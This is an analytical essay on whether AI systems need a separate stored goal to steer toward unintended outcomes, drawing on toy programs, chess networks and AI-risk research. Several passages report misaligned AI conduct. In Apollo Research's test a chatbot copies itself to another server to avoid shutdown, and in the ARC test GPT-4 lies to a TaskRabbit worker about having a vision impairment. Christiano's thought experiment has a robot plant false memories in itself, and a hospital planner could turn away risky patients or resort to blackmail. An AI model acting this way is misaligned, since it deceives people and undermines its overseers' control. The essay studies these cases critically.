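# Goal-directedness without a goal module

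## What counts as a goal module and as goal-directed behavior

A goal module is a separate component of an artificial system that stores a goal. A satellite navigation program, for example, stores the destination in its own field, which the route search reads. When a driver enters a new address, the same search finds a new route on the same map. Engineers have long built some AI systems this way. Most of today's AI systems, including the language models behind chat assistants, are neural networks, and their builders do not give them a separate field for a goal.

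This difference also appears in the dispute over AI risk, the worry that capable AI systems will steer toward outcomes their makers or users did not want. Some critics of the worry argue that a network without a stored goal has nothing of its own to pursue. Some defenders talk as though the system must contain a stored goal, often a utility function, which is a rule that ranks all outcomes by giving each one a number. Both groups move between claims about what is inside a system and claims about what it does, and the two kinds of claim need separate terms.

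### The component that stores a goal

A component is a goal module if people can locate it as a distinct part of the system, the system consults it when choosing actions, and people can change it without damaging the system's other abilities, so that the system pursues a new goal with the same competence. Changing a system's goal this way is called retargeting. A goal module is also called a goal slot or utility register.

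In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pictures a mind of this kind as a "goal slot" plus a "goal-pursuing engine", which includes its model of the world, its reasoning about means and its other skills. He calls goal-directedness "clean" when it divides this way, and "messy" when it comes from a tangle of local rules of thumb, impulses and desires in which it is hard to tell where the goals stop and the skills begin. He says he is not fully clear on the distinction, and he treats it as a spectrum with humans somewhere in the middle.

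Why would a neural network not get a goal module as a matter of course? The answer lies in how training works. A network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, which start out random. To train a language model, a program feeds it a stretch of text, and the network returns a probability for each possible next word. A loss function, which is a piece of code outside the network, scores the prediction: the less probability the network gave to the word that actually came next, the higher the loss L. An algorithm then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and adjusts all the weights, written together as θ, a little in that direction:

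θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and η sets the size of the step, which the program repeats many times. Later rounds of training often replace the prediction score with a reward, such as a rating from human judges, and shift the weights toward outputs that receive higher rewards.

The update rule changes all the weights together and doesn't refer to a goal component. The network's internals affect the updates only through the score of its outputs. Training might still produce a goal module, but engineers would then have to discover it. Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, told the podcast host Jim Rutt that, by contrast, humans wrote every line of a lot of traditional software. Brains may differ from both. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarizes the researcher Steven Byrnes's view that a mostly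 hardwired steering subsystem sets the goals and reward signals for a separate learning subsystem. The loss function plays a somewhat similar part during a network's training, but it doesn't become part of the trained network.

Training produces a policy, which is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, however that rule is implemented. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write it as π_θ(a | s), the probability that an agent with weights θ takes action a in state s. Every system that acts has a policy, including the navigation program, so having one doesn't show whether a system has a goal module. A system with a goal module keeps its goal g separate, so its policy can be written as F(a | s, g), and g can be replaced without changing F. For a trained network, engineers have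 π_θ(a | s) and a very large θ, and if the network has aims, they don't know in advance which weights to examine.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe language models as functions with billions of weights that are "unfathomable to the engineer". Researchers therefore train probes, small classifiers that try to decode information from a network's internal activity. Probes usually find a goal representation, which is information about a target that can be decoded from a system's internal states, whether or not it sits in a separate component. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, walk through mazes drawn in text toward a goal square. Their probes recovered a coarse map from the model's activity, with the rough positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map.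 This is good evidence of a goal representation, but a probe alone cannot show that the network uses this information to choose moves, and it doesn't provide a way to redirect the agent.

Experiments that intervene on the network get closer to the three conditions. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model lists of two to four programming sub-tasks. They found 122 attention heads (the parts of the network that fetch information from earlier text) whose output encodes the next sub-task before the model has written any code for it. When they copied that output into a run in a different programming language, the model carried out at least a good part of the copied sub-task in up to 96% of cases, using the new language's syntax. So the encoding helps to choose the action, and changing it redirects the model without destroying its ability to program.

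The case for a goal module is weaker on location. When the researchers cut the 122 heads off from the task text, the model did the next sub-task nearly as well as before. Performance dropped sharply only when they cut off a wider set of 250. The model also doesn't seem to hold on to the sub-goal. According to the researchers, it keeps recomputing the sub-goal by comparing the task description with the code written so far. By contrast, some models of human cognition use an older design, the goal stack, to keep a goal continuously active. The nearest thing to a stored goal in the coding experiment is the list of sub-tasks in the prompt, which the experimenters wrote. The result is fairly impressive as evidence of how a network follows instructions, but it is much weaker evidence about any goal a network might pursue without being told to.

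### Behavior that is goal-directed

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system reaches the same kind of outcome from varied starting points and despite obstacles. This definition doesn't refer to the system's components. It comes from the philosophy of biology, where Ernest Nagel and others identified persistence and plasticity as two marks of goal-directed systems. Persistence is returning to course after a disturbance, and plasticity is reaching the outcome from different starting points and so by different routes. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate both with a homing torpedo. The noise of passing whales pulls it off course, but it turns back toward its target ship once they have gone. It also finds the ship whether it starts from the south or the west.

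Lee and McShea measure the two marks. Persistence is how much more likely than chance a system is to move toward the goal from wherever a disturbance has left it. Plasticity is how much longer its path is than that of a perfect seeker starting at the same distance. They tried the measures on bacteria swimming toward a chemical and on a person following a heat gradient. They conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and varies with circumstances, and that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. They decline to set a score above which a system counts as goal-directed.

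Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree also makes an old puzzle less troubling. The puzzle is whether a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, since it rolls back to the bottom whenever someone pushes it. Nagel denied that it is, because the ball has no internal parts that respond to one another. But behavior alone can distinguish the ball from an animal. If someone glues a ridge across the bowl, the ball comes to rest behind it, while a rat that smells cheese on the far side climbs over. The difference becomes clearer as the range of obstacles widens.

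The maze agent falls somewhere in between. Its performance did not change significantly when Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated or transposed the mazes, or swapped start and goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But it made more wrong moves as the mazes grew and the walls thickened, and it was drawn to keys that opened nothing. It picked up the key in 17% of runs in mazes with no door. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. Failures like these are hard to interpret, because an agent that misses the goal may lack the skill to reach it rather than the aim. Measuring goal-directedness requires separating the two, which is not always possible from behavior alone.

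Steady pursuit can also come from habit. Psychologists test for this by changing the outcome and watching whether the behavior changes too. In an example from *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), the experimenter moves the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat soon stops running to the old spot, psychologists take that as a sign of a goal, but if it keeps going there, it was probably acting out of habit.

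Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of this can be objective. The same movements could mean that a mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and on their view a measure of goal-directedness captures only how well a chosen model fits the system. They are right that a score means nothing until someone specifies the outcome and the range of disturbances. But people arguing about risk can usually specify both. Someone worried that a system will keep copying itself to other machines can name that outcome and ask whether the system still reaches it when someone blocks the usual way. They may not need to settle first whether the system "really" wants to copy itself or does so as a means to something else.

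### Three things people call the AI's goal

Much confusion comes from using one phrase for three different things. Suppose a company trains a chat assistant on ratings from human judges, and an airline then instructs it to help customers rebook cancelled flights.

The training objective is a high rating. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, the standard meaning of "goal" is the training objective. Abel and Ho explain that a reward function assigns a number to each possible experience, and that the agent's goal is understood as accumulating as much of that reward as it can. The reward function is explicit and easy to find, but it is part of the training process.

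The prompt contains the instruction to rebook the flight. Like the navigation program's destination, this instruction is easy to find and edit, and the assistant will usually do the new task competently. But the prompt is an input to the network rather than a component of it, and it contains only what somebody asked for, so it isn't a goal module.

What the trained system steers toward depends on what the assistant brings about over many conversations. It might get people onto flights even when the booking system throws errors. Or it might bring conversations to a cheerful close, whatever the obstacle, while some customers are still stranded. In the second case, the assistant is steering toward an unintended end that neither the training code nor the prompt would mention. When people ask whether an AI might pursue something its makers did not want, they are asking only about this third sense.

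### The two inferences

The critic infers that a neural network cannot pursue unintended ends because it has no goal module, while the defender infers that AI systems must contain a stored goal because the risk from systems that pursue unintended ends is real.

Few real authors state the critic's argument so bluntly, but the computer scientist Lance Fortnow comes close in *Computers Don't Want* (2025). Reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he argues that a computer "does not have wants or desires, all it does is follow its instructions", and that apparent goal-oriented behavior is a product of training, not evidence of independent agency. His premise is broader than the critic's, since it would also cover the navigation program, which does store a destination. But like the critic, he draws a conclusion about agency from a description of the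 mechanism. On the other side, Carlsmith reports that when people who worry about AI imagine training changing an AI's goals, they mostly imagine it altering the contents of the goal slot and leaving the engine unchanged. He thinks it is a very open question whether real networks are divided this way.

Both inferences assume that steering toward an unintended end requires a goal module. The critic infers from the absence of a module that there is no such steering, while the defender infers from the steering that there is a module. If the premise is false, both arguments fail, though either conclusion could still be true. The premise is not obvious. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post from work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers a closely related claim only as a conjecture. It proposes that, given certain assumptions, an agent whose behavior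 is goal-directed will also divide internally into a goal and a process that optimizes for it. The post also leaves open whether a grab-bag of heuristics could reliably achieve complicated goals in diverse environments.

The same confusion affects the argument over whether an AI that knows what people value also cares about it. A system knows human values if it has information about what people want that it can use to answer questions, make predictions or plan. It cares about them if this information determines which outcomes it steers toward, even when another outcome would score better. A car salesman may know that a couple want a safe car for their children, and use that knowledge to sell them whichever car pays him the most commission. A salesman who cared would send them to another dealer if the safer car were there, and lose the sale. When the safest car also pays the best commission,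 the two salesmen may give the same pitch and sell the same car.

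## Steering without a goal module, and a goal module without steering

A few very small programs are enough to show that steering toward an outcome doesn't require a goal module, though the critic and the defender both assume it does.

### Four programs in a corridor

A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5. At each step a program can move one cell left, move one cell right or stay. Program A stores the line "goal = 5" and moves right if the current cell number is below the goal, moves left if it is above, and otherwise stays. Program B stores no goal, only a table that lists "right" for cells 1 to 4 and "stay" for cell 5.

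The two programs in this corridor behave the same way. Both move to cell 5 from any starting cell, and both return there if pushed to cell 2. They are equally persistent and plastic, so they are equally goal-directed, though only A has a goal module.

A and B differ in how many edits it takes to change their destination. Sending A to cell 2 takes one edit, from 5 to 2. Sending B there takes four: cell 2 changes from "right" to "stay", cells 3 and 4 from "right" to "left", and cell 5 from "stay" to "left". No single entry holds B's destination. If a programmer changed only the entry for cell 2, B would stop there if it started in cell 1, but if it started in cell 3 it would still walk to cell 5 and stay there. The number of edits B needs also grows with the length of the corridor. With a thousand cells, moving the destination from the last cell to cell 2 takes 999 edits in B and still only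 one in A.

Suppose the builder lengthens the corridor to eight cells. A, placed in cell 8, walks left to cell 5. B has no entries for cells 6, 7 and 8, so it cannot choose a move there, though it still works in the first five. But if the builder picked cell 5 because it was the end of the corridor, A now stops three cells short of the end, because it stores only the cell number and not the reason for choosing it.

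B gets to cell 5 without a goal module, but having one makes a system easy to retarget. Combined with a general rule that reads it, the module also lets the system act in situations its builder never listed.

Program C has a goal module but doesn't steer. It also stores "goal = 5", but it reads the goal only once, at the start. It then moves right four times (the goal minus one) and stops, which takes it to cell 5 if it starts in cell 1. If a programmer changes the goal to 2, C moves once and stops in cell 2, so its module is as easy to find and edit as A's. But if someone pushes C back two cells on the way to cell 5, it stops in cell 3. Program D stores nothing and picks every move at random.

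| | Steers toward cell 5 | Does not steer toward cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a goal module** | Program A: compares its cell with the stored goal at every step | Program C: reads the stored goal once, then counts out its moves blindly |
| **Has no goal module** | Program B: looks up its cell in a table | Program D: moves at random |

C doesn't fit its category perfectly, since it does reach cell 5 when it starts in cell 1 and nothing goes wrong. But goal-directedness comes in degrees, and C has much less of it than B, which has no goal module.

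### Measuring goal-directedness from behavior alone

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavior. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, quantifies how much ascribing a goal helps with that prediction.

An analyst first picks a utility function U, such as 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it. The next step is to work out how a system pursuing U would behave, without assuming that it is any good at it. For each average utility that the system could achieve, the analyst takes the policy that achieves exactly that much and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) These policies form a set, Π_U, which runs from hopeless to perfect. The score is how much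 better the best-fitting policy in the set predicts the system's actual choices than a blind guess does:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

π is the system's policy and D is one of its decisions. Pa_D is what the system can observe when it makes that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options it has. E_π is the average over outcomes when the system follows π.

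Take one decision with three moves, where the best move has utility 1 and the other two have utility 0. For a single decision, the policies in Π_U all have the form

π′(d) = exp(β·U(d)) / Σ exp(β·U(d′))

where the sum runs over the three moves and β sets how strongly the choice leans toward high utility. Suppose the system always picks the best move. The fit improves as β grows, and in the limit π′ gives that move a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0. A blind guess gives it 1/3, whose logarithm is about −1.10. The score is the difference, ln 3, or about 1.10 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), and no policy can score higher on a decision with three options. A system that picks the best move 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time scores about 0.46, and one that picks at random scores 0. In MacDermott and colleagues' own example, a mouse with two options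 goes toward the cheese 80% of the time and scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69.

Programs A and B must get the same score, because the formula depends on the system's policy and the environment but not on the machinery that produces the policy, including the line "goal = 5" in A's code. Suppose they start in cell 1 of the five-cell corridor, and the utility function gives 1 for being in cell 5 after four moves and 0 otherwise. Then each of the four steps has one best move, and both programs score 4 ln 3, about 4.39 nats. They would also tie under any other utility function.

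The measure gives a mouse that always runs away from the cheese the same score as one that always reaches it, because both are equally predictable from the cheese. The score also depends on the situations the system meets. In the eight-cell corridor, A and B still tie if they always start in cell 1, though B would be stuck in cell 6. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that understanding a network's internal algorithms might eventually give a more robust answer.

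Rajcic and Søgaard criticize the measure using cases where the system's behavior can't affect the outcome. In a maze with no cheese, every behavior scores 0, which is also the highest possible score there, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse hunting for cheese from one wandering about. They add that when a mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it turns, the result depends on how the analyst sets up the model. These are fair objections to treating the score as a fact about the mouse alone. They are weaker if we treat the score as evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend, because a system with a low score may still have a goal that the score gives no evidence for.

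### Chess with and without search

The corridor is a toy example, but chess programs differ in a similar way. Stockfish, generally considered the strongest chess engine, searches possible lines of play and uses an evaluation function to score the positions at the end of them. It then plays the move that leads to the best score against the opponent's best replies. Stockfish looks like a large-scale version of program A. If a programmer replaced its evaluation function with one that rewarded keeping both bishops, the engine would use the same search to protect its bishops.

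In practice the goal is less cleanly separated from the rest of the engine. Stockfish cannot play Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king and Black wins by capturing everything, because Black's objective is not checkmate. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) therefore uses Fairy-Stockfish, a separate program with built-in support for chess variants, as the opponent for Horde.

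Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, asked how far a network could get without search. They had Stockfish rate the legal moves in positions from 10 million online games, which gave them 15.3 billion ratings, and trained a network with 270 million weights to predict those ratings. To play, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. It doesn't examine the opponent's replies. In fast games against humans on the website Lichess it reached an Elo rating of 2895. (On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means taking about three-quarters of the points.)

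Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level, but the same network rated only 2299 in a tournament against other programs. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. They point out that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls. Their caution seems right, but the network is still a strong player. Memorization can't explain its strength, since almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

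This network is not quite a large version of program B, because it still computes a score for each move. Changing the last step to play the move with the lowest estimate would presumably produce a player that tries to lose, so one kind of retargeting is very easy. Networks that output a move directly are a closer match. Ruoss and colleagues trained a small one that solved 65.7% of a set of chess puzzles, against 83.3% for the score-based version of the same size, and their follow-up tests suggest that most of the gap came from having fewer training examples. The policy network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, also outputs moves directly. Playing on its own in the same tournament, it rated 2292, almost level with the score-based network's 2299. It reaches winning positions from many openings, against opponents who are trying to stop it, without using any score for winning.

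Networks without search have improved since. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes one that handles each square as a separate unit. On the scale that puts Ruoss and colleagues' network at 2299, it rated 2374 when it output moves directly and 2466 when it chose them by predicted result. Miłosz and colleagues then trained the released Chessformer further by having it play against itself without search. It solved slightly more puzzles and played as well as before or slightly better. When they trained a copy on puzzles alone, it got better at puzzles but lost roughly 260 Elo points, so skill at finding winning tactics is not the same as skill at steering whole games toward a win.

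Leela's policy network may do something like search internally, although no separate search program surrounds it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that a probe trained on the network could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, in positions where the network found a single best line. It also found that these representations of future moves affect which move the network chooses. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep, varying a lot with the position. But a representation of a future move is not a stored goal, and neither finding provides a way to make the network pursue something other than winning.

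A network also copes with new situations better than a table does. Mészáros and colleagues trained a network to imitate Stockfish's moves, leaving out all positions with extra pieces such as a third white queen. On boards with such extra pieces, the network still made a legal move 97.2% of the time, whereas a table would have had no entry. But it matched Stockfish's first choice on only 30.5% of those boards, compared with 56.3% of ordinary test positions, and on just 2% of extreme boards with up to 15 knights. The corridor example therefore doesn't show that every system without a goal module generalizes as poorly as B. B breaks down in cell 6 because it is a table, and a system can lack a goal module without being a table.

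Ruoss and colleagues' network also has a weakness in positions it has nearly won. It may estimate a nearly 100% chance of winning for each of several moves, and since it has no record of its earlier moves, it may switch back and forth between winning plans. Steering toward a high chance of winning is usually enough to win, but the network sometimes draws or even loses these games. The researchers patched this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves once they were all above 99%.

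### A program written without a goal

The chess networks steer toward winning because people trained them on moves or ratings from strong engines. In Arbital's *Optimization and goals*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how a program might end up pursuing a goal its builders tried to leave out.

He imagines a robot that should always take the action its user would approve of at that moment, without regard to later consequences. Its controller has two learned parts. One part, Act, reads the robot's memory s and outputs an action a. The other part, Mem, combines the memory with the latest observation x to produce the next memory:

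a_t = Act(s_t)

s_{t+1} = Mem(s_t, x_t)

The builders record a sequence of observations, a person scores each possible action at each step, and training adjusts both parts to raise the total score.

Act cannot plan; it only matches each memory with the action people would approve of most. But Mem has limited space, and what is worth remembering depends on what will happen later. If the user will ask tomorrow where the keys are, Mem should store their location today, even though the information brings no reward yet. Training therefore pushes Mem to choose memories for their long-term value, an effect Christiano calls the shadow of plans.

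During training this is harmless, because the recording is fixed and a different memory cannot change the next observation. Once the robot is in use, its memory affects its actions, and its actions affect what it sees later. Suppose Mem stores a false record that the user asked the robot to write down some fact. The robot writes it down and loses a little approval because nobody asked for it, but it can then look up the fact when needed and earn more approval overall. According to Christiano, a powerful enough Mem would learn this pattern as it learns others. In an extreme version, which he calls facetious, the false memory is an order to build another AI that maximizes the robot's future reward.

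The argument is weak at the step from training to use. False memories never increased approval in the recorded data, so training didn't directly push Mem toward them. They would appear only if Mem had become a general optimizer of future approval that could also notice new patterns once the robot was in use. Christiano doesn't claim that this must happen. He says that a weak enough Mem would show no goals, and that it is unclear whether goal-directed behavior would arrive before or after human-level performance. As a remedy, he considers training Mem only for its usefulness at the next step, but he thinks this relies on the optimistic assumption that the result would also work over longer periods. The thought experiment is still a useful warning against relying only on inspecting a design. Although the builders left planning out of the only part that acts, they would still need to check how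 the whole system behaves.

### The hospital planner

Program C has a goal module and steers badly because it never checks where it is. A system can also fail to pursue its stored objective because the component that scores its options reflects the world poorly. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who doubt that AI systems will scheme against people, give an example in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024).

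A hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate N possible plans for an operation. A classifier trained on past plans that did or did not lead to malpractice lawsuits estimates the odds of a lawsuit for each plan, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The classifier meets the conditions for a goal module fairly well. Engineers know where it is, the system uses it for every choice, and they could replace it with a classifier for infection risk without changing anything else.

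The system steers toward low lawsuit risk only by having the classifier choose among N plans that the language model writes. With N = 1 the classifier has no effect, and the hospital gets whatever plan the model happens to write. With N = 10 it gets the most cautious-looking of ten ordinary plans. Belrose and Pope compare the classifier to a Bayesian update on the language model's habits, because it makes some of the plans the model would have written anyway more likely. Predicting what the system does therefore requires knowing those habits as well as the classifier.

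A large N changes things. Suppose one in a million of the model's plans tells staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Suppose also that this plan gets the lowest estimate of all, because thorough cleaning went with few lawsuits in the hospital's records. If p is the chance that any single plan is of this kind, the chance that at least one turns up among N plans is

1 − (1 − p)^N

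If p is one in a million, the probability is about 1 in 100,000 for N = 10, about 63% for N = 1 million and nearly 100% for N = 10 million. The more plans the system considers, the more likely it is to choose one that treats nobody. A patient who never gets the operation may well sue.

Belrose and Pope expect absurd plans like this one, even for arbitrarily large N, rather than cunning ones such as blackmailing the administration into cancelling all surgery. They argue that the classifier learned simple features that separated safe plans from risky ones in the records. Blackmail is not one of the safe features, so replacing it with more talk of checking procedures will lower a plan's estimated risk.

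A trained network can also contain a correct evaluation that does not determine its actions. Leela's chess network has a second output, the value head, which predicts the result of the game. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 chess puzzles in which the network's middle layers had found the winning move but its final output was a different, usually quieter, move. In 97.0% of them, the value head rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network played. The researchers then shifted the network's internal activity away from its tendency to play safe, which recovered the winning move in 71.7% of cases. The network still plays strong chess overall, so it isn't aimless.

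### The planner with stronger search

Belrose and Pope conclude from the planner that even unlimited optimization toward a simple inner objective can fail to produce coherent pursuit of it. They concede in a footnote that a real inner optimizer is very unlikely to work by sampling N plans at random and picking one, but argue that its core dynamics would be similar.

Leela is a good test of this, because with search switched on it has the same parts as the planner. The policy network proposes moves, as the language model proposes plans, and the value head scores the resulting positions, as the classifier scores the plans. Search then favors moves that the policy network suggests or the value head scores well, and plays the one it has examined most. More search makes Leela much better at winning, whereas if the planner were typical, it should lead Leela to strange moves that exploit errors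 in the value head. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Leela's policy network rated 2,292 alone and the full system 2,858 with 400 simulations per move. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a larger gain for another engine of this type, from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search still added 137 points.

Several differences probably explain this. Chess search follows the real rules, so it scores positions that the moves would lead to, and a checkmate counts as a checkmate whatever the value head predicted. The planner's classifier scores the wording of a plan. Leela's value head learned from the results of games played with search, so a position it overrated would tend to appear in later training games with its true outcome. The classifier learned from historical plans, none of which came from a search through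 ten million candidates. Leela also chooses again after every reply, while the planner chooses once, like program C.

The planner with a large N does steer reliably toward plans with low estimates, but a system's own output is poor evidence of its goals. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, if the analyst allows enough utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions. The number of lawsuits is the useful outcome to measure, and the planner does badly on it.

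Someone could repair the planner by giving it what Leela has. The planner could then simulate what happens to the patient over the following year, estimate the chance of a lawsuit from the simulated events, and retrain on what actually happened. The cleaning plan would get a bad estimate because the simulated patient goes untreated. Plans for careful surgery would do well, but so would plans that turn away the riskiest patients or talk injured ones out of complaining, because those also reduce lawsuits. Whether the system would ever arrive at blackmail depends on whether the language model ever proposes it and how accurate the simulation is. Belrose and Pope ruled out blackmail because the classifier responds to features of the plan's text, but that reason no longer applies once the estimate depends on predicted events.

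## The inference from no goal module to no unintended ends

Written out in full, the critic's argument runs:

1. Only a system with ends of its own can pursue unintended ends.
2. Having an end requires a component that stores it and drives action.
3. Trained neural networks have no such component.

Therefore, trained neural networks cannot pursue unintended ends.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion must be true if all three premises are. But it is hard to find a critic who states the whole argument. The critics who come closest each support one part of it, and most stop well short of the conclusion.

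### A robot that misses its charger

The corridor from the previous section provides a test of the argument. Suppose a builder uses program B, the table that leads to cell 5, to drive a robot to its charger, and tests it only with the charger in cell 5. Someone then moves the charger to cell 2. B's table doesn't mention chargers, so a robot that starts in cell 1 rolls past the charger and stops in cell 5. If someone carries it back to cell 2, it returns to cell 5. The builder no longer wants the robot in cell 5, but B keeps taking it there, so B steers toward an unintended end.

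Premise 3 is true of B, which stores no destination, but the conclusion is false of it. So premise 1 or premise 2 must be false, and which one depends on what "end" means. If an end is an outcome that a system steers toward, B has one and premise 2 is false. If only a stored goal counts as an end, premise 2 is true by definition, but premise 1 is false because B pursues an unwanted outcome without having any ends. The critic could rescue premise 1 by saying that unintended ends must also be stored. The conclusion would then be true, but it would no longer rule out a robot that keeps leaving its charger.

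People who worry about AI are concerned with outcomes, so the first meaning is the relevant one, and the argument then depends on premise 2. The robot example shows that the lack of a goal module cannot be what prevents real networks from pursuing unintended ends, but it doesn't show that they pursue such ends.

### Who supplied the goal?

The phrase "ends of its own" in premise 1 is ambiguous. If it means ends that the system itself steers toward, wherever they came from, the premise is true and B satisfies it. The phrase may also mean ends that nobody gave the system, and some critics require still more, such as a body that the system has to keep alive. The premise is false on these stricter readings, because a navigation program given a mistyped address steers toward a place nobody wants to go, although it didn't come up with the address.

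The stricter reading matters because critics of famous experiments often point out that people supplied the goal. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reexamines two such experiments. In the popular version of the first, GPT-4 decided to hire a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle that keeps bots off websites. The transcripts show that researchers at the Alignment Research Center had told it to hire a human to open an account with a captcha-solving service. They also gave it a false name and a credit card, dealt with the worker on its behalf, and reminded it what it was doing when it lost track.

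The second experiment comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The researchers told a chatbot that its goal was to advance renewable energy and that "nothing else matters". They also gave it a company email that explained its planned shutdown and spelled out how it might copy itself. In the popular version, the chatbot learned that its operators would replace it and copied itself to another server simply because it did not want to be shut down. The journalist concludes that there is no reason to fear AIs developing a will to live and then tricking or destroying people, "Unless, of course, we tell them to."

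The prompts do undercut the popular versions, since the model didn't come up with the overall goal in either case. But people can give a system a goal without specifying everything it does to pursue it. GPT-4 told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the essay doesn't report that anyone asked it to. According to the essay, this excuse was statistically likely because writing about captchas often mentions visually impaired people. That may well explain where the lie came from, but it doesn't mean the researchers requested it.

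Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who had told the server story in a lecture, gave the journalist a more general argument. He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realize it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answered that human intelligence doesn't work this way, since someone who goes to get a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the resources in the world. Her answer is a good reason to doubt that Hinton's argument holds for every such agent. But Mitchell doesn't make the much stronger claim the critic needs, that no system ever picks up a subgoal people did not want. She warned that systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

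### The price of a separate goal

Premise 3 is an empirical claim about what training produces. Belrose and Pope give the best reason to believe something close to it in the section "Goal slots are expensive" of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They expect training to produce networks whose goals and skills are not cleanly separate, and they rely on Beren Millidge's essay *Orthogonality is expensive*.

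The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, usually understood as the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that engineers could build a highly intelligent system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a single system could switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. He argues that only the second requires a lot of resources. Some readers objected that the thesis had always been about what is possible, and he conceded that he needed a better name for his topic. Belrose and Pope replace "orthogonality" with "separation" when they quote him, which fits his meaning.

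A fully separated system has a world model that predicts consequences, a reward function that ranks them, and a planner that picks the plan with the best predicted result. Such a system is easy to retarget, but it has to plan again at every step, which takes a lot of computation. The corridor allows three possible moves at each step, so a planner that looks four moves ahead checks 3⁴ = 81 sequences, and one that looks ten moves ahead checks 3¹⁰ = 59,049, while B looks up one entry. Training can likewise build the results of planning into a network's weights, so the network doesn't have to work them out each time. Millidge calls this amortizing the cost.

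The separated system also needs more information. If it might receive any goal, it has to learn and keep facts that are useless for its present one. A specialized system can ignore those facts, as B ignores the charger, but it is less flexible. According to Millidge, a policy learned for one reward function "may be really bad" under another.

This is a convincing explanation of why training wouldn't produce full separation by default, but premise 3 is the stronger claim that there is no goal component at all. Millidge describes a trade-off in which full separation is one extreme, and he says that humans and powerful deep learning systems show "differing degrees of modularity". The best point on that trade-off presumably also depends on the task. Keeping goals separate is wasteful for a system that does only one thing, but a chat assistant has to take on whatever its users ask for. A commenter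 on his essay said that large models trained on broad data are already good at pursuing any goal that would be plausible in that data. So the argument that separation is wasteful is weakest for general-purpose systems, which are also the ones that worry people most.

The cost argument also gives reason to worry. If training spreads an objective through all of a network's skills, engineers who discover that the objective is wrong cannot fix it with one edit, just as a programmer could not redirect program B with one edit. Another reader of the essay pointed out that the argument implies some goals will be easy to instill and others hard, depending on the training. A chat model should be easy to align with friendly conversation, while an agent trained to win long games might be easy to align with seeking power and hard to align with small talk.

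We can't yet settle premise 3 by looking inside networks. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that current methods for matching a network's internal features to everyday psychological categories are too fragile for this. If so, failing to find a goal module is weak evidence that there isn't one. Premise 3 may well be true of most networks, but the critic's argument would fail even if it were true of all of them.

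### Following instructions

Critics rarely state Premise 2 as an explicit claim that goals need a storage place. More often they describe how a computer works and conclude that nothing of that kind could have ends. Lance Fortnow does this in *Computers Don't Want*. He thinks of computing as a Turing machine, an idealized device that follows simple instructions as it reads input, uses memory and produces output. He writes that treating such a system as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

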